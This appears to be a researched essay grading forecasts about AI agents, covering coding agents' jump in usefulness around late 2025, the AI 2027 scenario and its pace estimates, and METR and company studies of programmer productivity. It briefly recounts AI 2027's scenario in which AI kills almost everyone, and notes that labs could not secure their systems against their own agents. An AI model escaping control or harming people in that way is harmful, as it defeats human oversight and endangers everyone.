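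There is only weak evidence on whether people can check agents' work less without letting more errors through. Willison lets his agents act without asking for his approval, and wrote in December that this "hasn't burned me yet", which he considers a problem in itself. If each session carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, someone who ran 1,000 sessions would have a 90% chance of having no disaster. In January, Willison predicted a serious security failure within a year, but admitted that he makes a similar forecast every six months and had been wrong each time. Ford said the websites and apps his agent produced might be "flawed, but credible", which is fine for a hobby but not for a payroll system.

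### Other explanations for the change

Most of these accounts come from people who write about software for a living or for pleasure, and by February Willison was calling posts about agents getting good in November a "genre". Programmers who tried the new models over Christmas and noticed nothing special had much less reason to write about it, so the posts can't show what share of programmers noticed an improvement.

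Revenue is a better check on enthusiasm, but the available figures don't show a break in the trend. Claude Code's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion on 2 December to more than $2.5 billion by early February, doubling about every seven weeks. If it had started at about $20 million at the February 2025 launch and doubled at that pace throughout, it would have reached the same two figures. Monthly data from before December would be needed to tell whether growth sped up or was steady all along.

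The Christmas break probably made the change look more abrupt than it was. Fowler and Willison both note that people who were normally too busy to experiment had two weeks to try the new models, which would explain why so many of them noticed at once. But the break can't explain the reports of people who were already using agents heavily and could compare the new models with ones they had used a few weeks before. Karpathy was using agents daily in October, and Willison used Claude Code's web version almost every day from its launch that month.

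Another possibility is that the software around the models improved. AI researcher Nathan Lambert had used coding agents extensively for six to nine months when he wrote *Claude Code Hits Different* for Interconnects. He felt the jump came weeks after Anthropic put Opus 4.5 into Claude Code, and suspected that "a small product change" had produced large gains, real or perceived. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told LeadDev that people had learned to use the models better and built better tools and safeguards around them.

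Agents could have become more useful under any of these explanations, since a programmer saves the same afternoon whether the improvement came from the model or the program around it. The explanations are more of a problem for forecasters, because benchmark trends mostly track models, and a developer could make an agent much more useful through a product change that those trends don't predict.

Codex's growth in later months makes it unlikely that its popularity was a passing fashion. According to OpenAI, Codex passed five million weekly users at the end of May 2026, and by July more than a million people were using it for work other than software. Some of the later growth may be temporary, since it followed a new model and OpenAI repeatedly reset its usage limits to encourage use. ChatGPT agent, by contrast, had lost most of its users within a few months of its launch.

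Coding agents probably became useful for a much wider range of work around the end of 2025, at least for skilled programmers. The section on programmer speed discusses how much faster they made those programmers. Lambert found agents far easier to use for new programs than for the large existing ones that companies depend on, where new code has to meet strict standards. Karpathy's asterisks may refer to some of the same difficulties.

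### Who saw it coming

In their January 2025 forecasts, none of the executives singled out programming or the end of the year. Amodei singled out programming that March when he forecast the share of code AI would write, but his dates were months earlier. Willison expected agents to fail. METR's trend included no date for such a change either.

Even close observers took several weeks to recognise the change. On the day Opus 4.5 came out, Willison published a post about why new models were getting harder to evaluate. On 31 December he still named the February launch of Claude Code as the most impactful event of 2025. He first wrote about an inflection point on 4 January, about six weeks after Opus 4.5's release. Karpathy's statement came in late February and Fowler's article on 1 May.

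Newport's article on why AI hadn't transformed people's lives appeared in The New Yorker in the last days of December, in the middle of this period. He was right about most office work. But anyone who judged agents in general at the end of the year did so just as programmers' opinions of them were changing fastest.

### Grading the forecast by kind of work

| Kind of work | Did agents join in during 2025? | Main evidence |
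|---|---|---|
| Programming | Yes, for many programmers, and much more at the end of the year | $1 billion in annualized revenue for Claude Code; experts who nearly stopped writing code by hand |
| Searching and writing up findings | Partly | Willison found agents good at this, and ordinary chatbots took over much of it |
| Forms, bookings and shopping | No | ChatGPT agent lost about three quarters of its users |
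| Reports, spreadsheets and accounts | No | High failure rates on office tasks; ChatGPT Work came in July 2026 |
| A whole job, as an employee does it | No | Agents could not learn from instructions as a new colleague would |

Altman's claim that the first agents might join the workforce is correct if a tool that programmers direct all day counts as having joined. He put "join the workforce" in quotation marks, which allows that reading. Newport thinks Altman meant something more like a human employee who receives projects, and by that standard the forecast failed. Newport's overall verdict that "none of that ended up happening" is too harsh, because he treats Claude Code and Codex as achievements of previous years, but Anthropic released Claude Code and OpenAI released Codex in 2025.

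The second half of Altman's sentence, about the output of companies, was less accurate. Suppose OpenAI earned the $1.4 billion it expected from agents in 2025 and Claude Code earned $1 billion, a generous assumption, since its revenue only reached that annual rate towards the end of the year. If customers got $10 of extra work for every dollar they spent, the total would be $24 billion. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so even if all these customers were American, the gain would be less than 0.1% of output. Other companies sold agents too, but their sales would have to have been many times larger to change the conclusion.

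A few companies may have seen a material change, especially small software firms building products from scratch. Peter Steinberger, who founded a software company, wrote on his blog that he could ship code "at a speed that seems unreal". Altman's statement could therefore be true of some companies, and he didn't say how many he meant.

Claims about other occupations often confuse what agents could do with what firms have done. In a New York Times article that Newport criticises, the educator Sal Khan reported hearing that agents were "capable" of replacing 80% of the staff in a call centre. Even if that is accurate, it shows only that the replacement is feasible. Evidence of usefulness would require the call centre to hand its calls to agents and find that customers still got their problems solved.

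The more extreme forecasts of 2025 failed. One commentator on X said that the general-purpose agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review that collects and grades forecasts, marks this as false and finds that most of the checkable forecasts for 2025 overestimated AI. It also warns that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most from AI.

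Marcus did better than the executives on browser agents, which were as unreliable as he had said. He was also right that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, but he deserves little credit for this because such a large change in one year was always very unlikely. His record on programming is harder to grade because he had made an exception for "very narrow use cases". That could be stretched to cover programming, although an industry that employs millions of people is not very narrow. In his August 2025 article, he also criticized coding agents for producing a lot of repetitive code that was hard to debug, and wrote that without a different kind of AI he didn't see "how agents can work out". Within about four months, many of the programmers who knew these tools best had concluded the opposite about their own work.

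## The AI 2027 scenario measured against 2025 and 2026

Most of the executives who predicted agents for 2025 gave few details beyond the year. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a much more specific forecast that tells the story of AI's progress a few months at a time. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who had written a similar story in 2021. People took AI 2027 seriously partly because the earlier story had a reputation for accuracy.

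### A forecast of 2026 from 2021

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), published more than a year before ChatGPT came out, describes each year from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then wrote one of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on. He had to invent many details, and he expected the real world to depart from the story quickly.

In the story, the chatbots of 2022 are fun but erratic, and most of the apps built on language models in 2023 don't work. Developers combine many calls to a model into "bureaucracies", his word for what people now call agents, and models write notes to themselves as they work. By 2024 these systems can do impressive things but still fail too often at most tasks. In 2025 companies care more about letting models run longer before they answer than about making them bigger. In 2026 AI assistants "finally work for various serious economic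 tasks", though they have not yet sped up world economic growth.

Jonny Spicer graded the story's predictions for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). Of 35 claims, he judged 19 completely right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. Seven of the nine claims for 2022 were completely right, compared with seven of the 16 for 2024. Technical claims were more accurate than claims about society, and AI tended to be more capable than the story predicted.

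Spicer spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition. He also changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was then writing AI 2027 with Kokotajlo. The claim that in 2022 "the hype is building" would have been hard to get wrong, but others were much riskier, such as the prediction of how much computing power the largest training run of 2024 would use.

Kokotajlo assessed his own predictions in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He thinks he was right about agents and assistants but basically wrong to predict that a flood of AI propaganda would split the internet into political territories. He also expected new factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but they were late and the shortage got worse. He had predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, and says there are already billions.

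Kokotajlo was partly wrong about how agents would develop. In his story, companies train language models on games, starting with Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, which AI masters in 2025. In reality, an AI called Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, and companies trained their agents on mathematics, programming and web research instead of games. Kokotajlo told Collier he should have thought more about the business side, since processing a video game's images is expensive and would bring in little revenue.

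The claim about assistants holds for programming but much less for errands. The story's example is an assistant that buys a USB stick on request, and most subscribers who tried ChatGPT agent for such errands stopped using it. Kokotajlo also expected too little of AI in the physical world. The story has no driverless cars in sight in 2023, when Waymo was already carrying passengers. He mentions this prediction as evidence that he had not expected too much of AI in that area.

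In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo's earlier forecasting post, "He got it all right," and then listed some exceptions. Alexander helped write AI 2027, so he is not a neutral judge. Kokotajlo is more modest and says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. His post is also famous partly because its predictions did well. His answer to critics is that they should produce a forecast that was more accurate. That is a fair reply to someone who points out a single error, but it can't show how much of his success was skill.

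The published story also ends before its most extreme claims. In a later comment on the post, Kokotajlo said that in 2021 his median forecast for advanced AI was about 2029, and that in his unfinished draft AI took over the world in 2027. Readers who expected such AI to be decades away had found the published years plausible without noticing where they led.

### How AI 2027 got its dates

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. AI improves mainly at programming until the end of 2026, then fully automates it in early 2027. These AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems, and by the end of the year AI is far better than the best people at every mental task. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and makes its AI safe.

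*AI 2027* was based on trend extrapolation, war games, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes, according to its authors' summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Lifland explained the dates in more detail in a podcast interview with Filan, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. When the team started writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2027. He thought models were already good at most things except long tasks, and that scaling up training on long tasks a few more times might be enough. He also knew of no benchmark on which AI, if the trend continued, would reach the top score later than 2027.

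By publication, the lead author's median forecast had moved to 2028, but the team kept the story's original dates, partly because moving them by a year would have meant rewriting much of it. All the authors still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

METR published its graph of time horizons shortly before the scenario appeared, and the team used it to support the date. Lifland's model extended the trend until it reached a "superhuman coder", an AI that a company would value as much as 30 copies of each of its programmers, all working 30 times as fast. The model gave 45% weight to steady exponential growth, 45% to growth in which each doubling takes less time than the last, and 10% to slower growth.

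Lifland argues for faster growth on the grounds that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Its horizon will then be infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. He also suspects that an agent needs fewer new skills to go from a 100-year task to a 500-year task than from a one-minute task to a five-minute task.

The forecast date depends heavily on the size of this effect. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after *d*/(1 − *r*) months. With *d* at four months, that is 40 months if *r* is 0.9, 80 months if it is 0.95, and 33 years if it is 0.99. The actual model measured growth against computing power and better algorithms instead of calendar time, but it was sensitive in the same way. Lifland told Filan that he had set *r* at 0.9 because it seemed roughly reasonable. He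 admits that anyone with different intuitions can get a very different date from the same data.

For the rest of 2027, the team estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next, and divided that time by how much AI would speed them up. Lifland gave a rough example from memory, in which three years of human work at five times the speed would take about seven months.

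A mistake in the first model made its dates too early. The model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, progress would double and stay doubled. But the easiest discoveries come first, so the same effort later produces less progress. Outsiders, including Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal, found problems with the model, and the team changed it. Lifland accepts some of titotal's criticisms but rejects the broader argument that this sort of forecasting has little value.

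### What a pace of 65% means

The AI 2027 authors measure the pace of real progress against their scenario. A pace of 1 means progress is on schedule, 2 means twice as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario has a leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after publication, so the simplest calculation gives a pace of one third.

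In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. The scenario, published in April 2025, places the takeoff from automated programming to superintelligence in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the takeoff would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029.

| Pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
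|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

The authors think the estimate in the last row is too early, because companies can't keep increasing their computing power and staff as fast as they have been. After allowing for this, they estimate that the takeoff will happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

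Extending the scenario's timeline to match the pace measured so far assumes that its later events will be delayed in the same proportion. That pace may be a poor guide to 2027, because people were still doing most of the research through the end of 2025, while AI does it in the scenario's 2027.

### The grades for 2025

| Forecast | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
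| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Length of coding task AI completes 80% of the time | A path to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | Pace of 1.04, or 0.66 against the published graph |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Rising from early 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the authors had placed it at the start |
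| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

The SWE-bench score rose from 72% by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Respondents to AI Digest's survey also overestimated progress on this benchmark and underestimated revenue, which suggests that AI 2027 was not unusual in this. In a ChatGPT-drafted comment on the AI Futures Project's grades, one reader pointed out that OpenAI has since found flawed tests in the benchmark. If those tests rejected correct solutions, they made the models' progress look slower than it was.

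The time horizon has two grades because the graph that the team shared in 2025 contained an error. METR's results were moving at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on that graph. The model's correct output at the time included many possible paths, and the results were moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central path among those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. The 1.04 grade is a better test of the model, but the 0.66 grade is fairer to readers because they saw the graph.

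Even the higher grade is weak support for a takeoff in 2027, because the scenario has task lengths doubling ever faster, with the steepest growth at the end. In its central path, AI can complete tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, 80% of the time by the end of 2026. METR's figure for Mythos in May was 3 hours and 6 minutes. To reach 120 hours by the end of December, that figure would have to double about every six weeks, but recent estimates of the doubling time are around four months.

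The low grade for research speed is harder to interpret. AI 2027 was written before METR published the trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The authors later concluded that they had overestimated AI's effect in early 2025, and their estimate for the end of 2025 only matched what they had assumed for the start. When a reader called the grade surprisingly low, they replied that the effect had grown considerably during 2025 and that the grade was "arguably" too harsh. But the scenario's takeoff depends on how much AI speeds up research, so a lower starting level delays it.

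The 65% figure also depends on how the authors average the items. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on pace. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. If the seven computing items averaged 95%, for example, the other eight would average about 58%. The authors preferred to average within each category first, which lowers the result to between 58% and 66%, depending on the method. They argue, soundly, that the main uncertainty is how much ability a given amount of computing power produces, and that ability itself can be measured directly.

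### Impressive in theory, unreliable in practice

AI 2027 was most accurate about how useful agents would be in practice. It predicted that in mid-2025 personal assistants would be able to order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, would check with the user before buying anything, and would "struggle to get widespread usage". Specialised agents would start to change the coding and research professions out of public view. The agents would be "impressive in theory" but "in practice unreliable", though many companies would still find a use for them.

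This prediction was very close to what happened. ChatGPT agent did not become popular, while Claude Code had more than $500 million in annualized revenue by September. Neither the executives in the previous section nor Marcus had distinguished programming from errands so clearly. The timing made the prediction somewhat easier, because OpenAI had released Operator and Anthropic had released Claude Code before AI 2027 came out.

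"AI 2027" got some details wrong. Few people gave coding agents instructions through office chat programs such as Slack, and the agents may have been slightly more reliable than the story suggests. In the scenario, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but the authors think the real leader was at most two months ahead. AI also helped much more with writing code than with other parts of AI research.

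### The grades for 2026

In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75% in his own forecast. Not all of the rise from 65% reflects faster AI progress, because the two figures measure somewhat different things. The project had dropped its predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the missed one for SWE-bench, and for late-2025 computing power. It had also started to estimate AI's effect on research separately for public models and for those that companies use internally.

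The authors thought their section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The next section was mostly wrong. In it, China's government recognizes the importance of AI, merges the country's AI projects and gives priority to getting more chips, but the authors saw no sign of this. Their estimate of the technical gap between the US and China was more accurate. They had put it at about six months, compared with about seven in one analysis.

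In the story, OpenBrain also protects itself against organised criminals and disgruntled employees by this time. The authors judged that OpenAI and Anthropic could not yet secure their systems against their own AI agents. Their largest numerical error was about how much AI mattered to people, which did not increase in the survey they had chosen. They suspect they picked a poor measure, which may be true, but a forecaster can offer that explanation for almost any wrong prediction.

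### Later, then sooner

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Human-level AI in 2027 | Human-level AI in the mid-2030s |
| April 2025 | Human-level AI in 2028 | Human-level AI in about 2031, superhuman coder in 2030 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Human-level AI in 2030, automated coder in late 2029 | Human-level AI in 2035, automated coder in early 2032 |
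| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Automated coder in mid-2030 |

An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all of its human programmers. This is an easier milestone than the "superhuman coder" used in 2025, so Lifland's forecasts for programming moved later by more than the table shows. The dates for his April 2026 change come from *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

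Correcting the mistake about research speed was one reason the forecast dates moved later. The shifts to earlier dates followed METR's enlarged set of tasks, the growing popularity of coding agents, and other evidence. When Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2030, he still gave it about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, according to Lifland's interview with Filan.

These changes don't fit the habit Alexander suspects AI researchers have of giving the same number of years whenever someone asks. Kokotajlo's median was about eight years away in 2021 and about four years away at the start of 2026. It has stayed between 2027 and 2030 throughout, so the next few years will test it.

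The August update made the forecasts slightly earlier again and added two forecasting methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, the authors' favourite, extrapolates uplift. Kokotajlo's version uses only three estimates: that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

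The result depends heavily on the current uplift, which nobody has measured well. The same calculation gives May 2029 if the uplift is only 1.2, and autumn 2027 if it is 4, the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's own staff.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the authors chose the inputs for each method by judgement, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They acknowledge they may have steered towards their existing views without noticing, and Lifland saw some results before choosing his numbers. Co-author Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

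The update also says that the forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically possible. If a government slows it down, the forecasts no longer apply. This condition makes them more useful for discussing policy but harder to grade, since people will disagree about how much any slowdown contributed to a missed date.

### The authors as judges

Authors who grade their own scenario can be too generous, as can other forecasters who choose their own measures. The AI Futures Project reduces this problem for the numerical items by publishing its spreadsheet, so outsiders can change the weights or dispute an outcome. It also chose the less flattering average, which suggests that it was not simply trying to look good.

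The scenario's qualitative predictions are much easier to meet than its numerical ones. The project says that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, but it doesn't count them or attach probabilities. Some had little chance of being wrong. For example, the project admits that a passage on how companies train models to follow written principles was already true when it was published.

Readers who commented on the AI Futures Project's grades found more serious problems. AI 2027 describes companies updating models "frequently", and the project graded this as correct because releases had become more frequent. One reader had taken it to mean retraining every day or week on the latest news, and would have given a B or B minus. The project replied that the story introduces that kind of continual learning only in early 2027. The reply is reasonable, but the original sentence would have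 been graded as correct at almost any rate of updates.

Another reader asked how the passages about Agent-1, OpenBrain's model in late 2025, could be mostly correct when no such model seemed to exist. On the team's graph, Agent-1 can complete tasks that take between a week and a month 80% of the time. The objection is strong. The passages mostly describe Agent-1 as good at coding, hacking and helping with research, which could also be true of a much weaker model.

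In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain uses its best models internally for months before the public gets anything comparable. An outside reader estimated that the real delay was about one month, and an author agreed, saying he had forgotten to mention it. A shorter delay matters for usefulness because customers get the best coding agents almost as soon as the company's own researchers do.

When Collier asked how much his record should make people trust the rest of AI 2027, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He pointed out that the new scenario covers fewer years than the old one but many more changes in technology, including AI that learns continuously and AI that does its own research. In February 2026 the authors expected that at the end of the year it would still be hard to be confident whether the takeoff would happen in 2027, even though in the scenario it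 would be due to begin within weeks.

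## Forecasts of how much AI would speed up programmers

The AI Futures Project's favourite forecasting method starts from an estimate of uplift, the gain in speed or output from using AI. When METR measured uplift among experienced programmers in early 2025, economists, machine-learning researchers and the programmers themselves all predicted that AI would save a good deal of time, but the programmers took longer when they used it.

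### The trial of early 2025

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 programmers who completed 246 real tasks between February and June 2025. All contributed regularly to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years and the project had more than a million lines of code.

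Each programmer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The tasks took two hours on average. METR then randomly chose, with equal odds, whether to allow generative AI on each task. It allowed AI on 136 tasks and not on the other 110. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

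| | Change in time with AI | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| METR's measurement | +19% | 71 minutes |

The measured effect is the average time with AI divided by the average time without it, minus one. The raw times gave an increase of 34%, but the coin tosses had happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. METR corrected for this with a regression that used the programmers' forecasts of the time without AI as a measure of difficulty. This lowered the estimate to 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The interval barely excludes zero, and all the forecasts fall far outside it.

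The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without. But they misjudged how AI would change those times. After finishing the work, they still thought AI had saved them 20% of their time, an error of 39 percentage points.

METR defined the tasks before the coin toss because AI can inflate other measures of output. In this trial, programmers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast the tasks would take. Since they also took 19% longer, they wrote roughly a quarter more code per hour worked. A study that counted lines would therefore have reported a gain, even though the tasks took longer with AI.

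### Where the forecasts came from

METR told the experts how the trial worked and which projects took part, and offered them up to $50 or $100 for accurate forecasts. The experts could also have known of earlier experiments, two of which had found speed-ups of 56% and 21%. Their average forecasts happen to fall almost exactly halfway between these two figures.

But the experiment that found 56% had programmers build a very basic web server, an exercise that had probably appeared many times in AI models' training data. Larger trials pointed to a smaller effect. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three company experiments with 4,867 programmers. A tool that suggests code completions raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, equivalent to 21% less time per task. Someone who had used this figure as their forecast would still have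 got the direction wrong, but would have missed by 40 points instead of nearly 60.

### Why AI slowed them down

The programmers were slower when they had the option to use AI, so they must sometimes have used it when it didn't help. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five.

One factor was this over-optimism. Another was that the programmers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and they lost more time on the tasks they knew best. The projects were also large and complicated, and making a good change took a lot of unwritten knowledge that the AI didn't have. The AI was also unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept. In the screen recordings that METR analysed, they spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output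 and another 4% waiting for it.

METR found evidence against some of the more obvious explanations for the slowdown. Programmers who worked in much the same editor with and without AI were still 24% slower with AI, and programmers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. However, the trial was too small to separate the causes reliably, and METR calls this part of the analysis speculative.

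Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told IBM's Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study doesn't fully explain why the programmers thought they had saved time. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for more productive work. Many also kept using Cursor, but voluntary use may not prove that a tool is practically useful, because people may choose one that makes work more pleasant without making it faster.

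### How far the result reaches

Becker and colleagues did not claim that AI slows down programmers in general. They thought it could save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and they cautioned that better models might soon speed up even the people they had studied. In early tests, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for the projects in the study by themselves, but they left out documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules.

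Sixteen programmers are also too few to settle the general question. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* treats the trial as one of many that researchers could have run with other people and projects. It estimates a 66% to 79% chance that AI slowed programmers on average, depending on how much the results of such trials would differ. Almost no comparable trials exist, so the paper's assumptions about this variation come from medicine and economics. It is still reasonable to conclude, as the paper does, that the trial refutes the forecasts for this group of programmers but is weak evidence about programmers elsewhere.

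### The follow-up that broke down

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Some of the new recruits' projects were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe the problems with the experiment in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
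|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten returning programmers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new programmers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign in this table means that programmers finished sooner with AI. METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread as a slowdown, and some secondary accounts have got the direction wrong. Others get the direction right but report the figure with too much confidence. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR’s developer productivity research* that posts announcing an 18% productivity boost leave out METR's view that the data are unreliable. These posts also understate the implied gain, since a programmer who needs 18% less time per task gets 22% more done in an hour.

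The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking".

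Leaving out tasks like these makes AI look less helpful than it is. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that take equally long without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 30%. If she keeps those four out of the experiment, it measures a saving of only 10%. METR (2026) therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the time saved.

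Other problems had less predictable effects. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some programmers from accepting tasks they would have to do without AI. Programmers who ran an agent in the background while doing something else found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some programmers' work also differed in quality when they used AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

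In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing tasks matter. In the data as a whole, AI reduced the time tasks took by about 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where the programmer had expected to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. If half of all tasks and programmers were missing, and they resembled those with the largest savings in the data, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour AI, but the true saving could still be above 20%, because nobody knows what the missing tasks were like.

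AI very probably helped these programmers more in late 2025 than at the start of the year. The ten who returned came from a group that had clearly been slower with AI, and they were later estimated to be considerably faster with it, even though the missing tasks made the estimated speedup smaller. How much more AI helped is unknown.

Forecasters had become much less sure by then. In December 2025, traders on *By what percentage will using AI slowdown/speedup developers*, a question on the play-money forecasting site Manifold, gave about even odds that the second study would find that AI saved any time. Very few people took part, so this is weak evidence of what experts thought. The question was also hard to resolve, because METR published two estimates that fell in different answer ranges and trusted neither.

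### What programmers say in 2026

From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, academics and founders about AI's effect on their work. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three ways how much more valuable AI had made their work, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of these questions, respondents said AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

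Speed and value differ because people take on different work once AI makes it faster, as METR (2026) explains with an example. An engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four changes to a program, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a change but doesn't help with documents, so she produces four documents and eight changes a day. That work would take 12 hours without AI, which suggests an uplift of 50%. But her original day's work now takes six hours, an uplift of 33%.

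The gain in value lies between these two figures. For example, if the value of her work is the square root of the product of documents and changes, it rises by 41%. The gap widens as AI gets faster. If a change takes one hour instead of five, the same method gives an uplift of 200% on the new work, 67% on the old work and 124% in value. A programmer who says that AI makes her three times as fast may be right about the work she does now, much of which she would not have started without AI.

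Even the answers about value are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and was confident both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

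### Twice as many changes at one company

Studies can avoid relying on programmers' own accounts by using records of what they produce. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set a target of doubling output per engineer within a year using AI. He chose to measure output by pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at the company until April 2026.

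The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3. The pull requests also became larger, and extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase, so the programmers did not hit the target just by splitting up their work or working more days.

Not all of the rise was due to AI. He and his colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its previous level by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and his colleagues think these methods are too strict because both attribute the general rise in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI, but they concede that the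 exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Programmers produced about 12% more when they first started using AI, and the rest of the gain came slowly as they used it more. The study could not show whether the new coding models of late 2025 caused a jump, because an invented release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

The code's age mattered more than the programmer's seniority. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain could be due to chance. This fits METR's finding that AI helped least in large, mature projects. It also helps reconcile the METR trial with a study in *Science* of 30 million contributions to public code. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, that study found that the gains went to experienced programmers. An experienced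 programmer may gain a lot from AI in a new or unfamiliar project but lose time using it in code she has maintained for years.

With the extra code, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Programmers also commented on fewer of the changes they reviewed.

One sign of an inflection point in AI's usefulness is that programmers check code less without errors increasing. The available evidence on errors is encouraging. Programmers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes, and bug fixes were not unusually common after changes written with AI. But these measures are crude, because they don't count faults that nobody has noticed yet or code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

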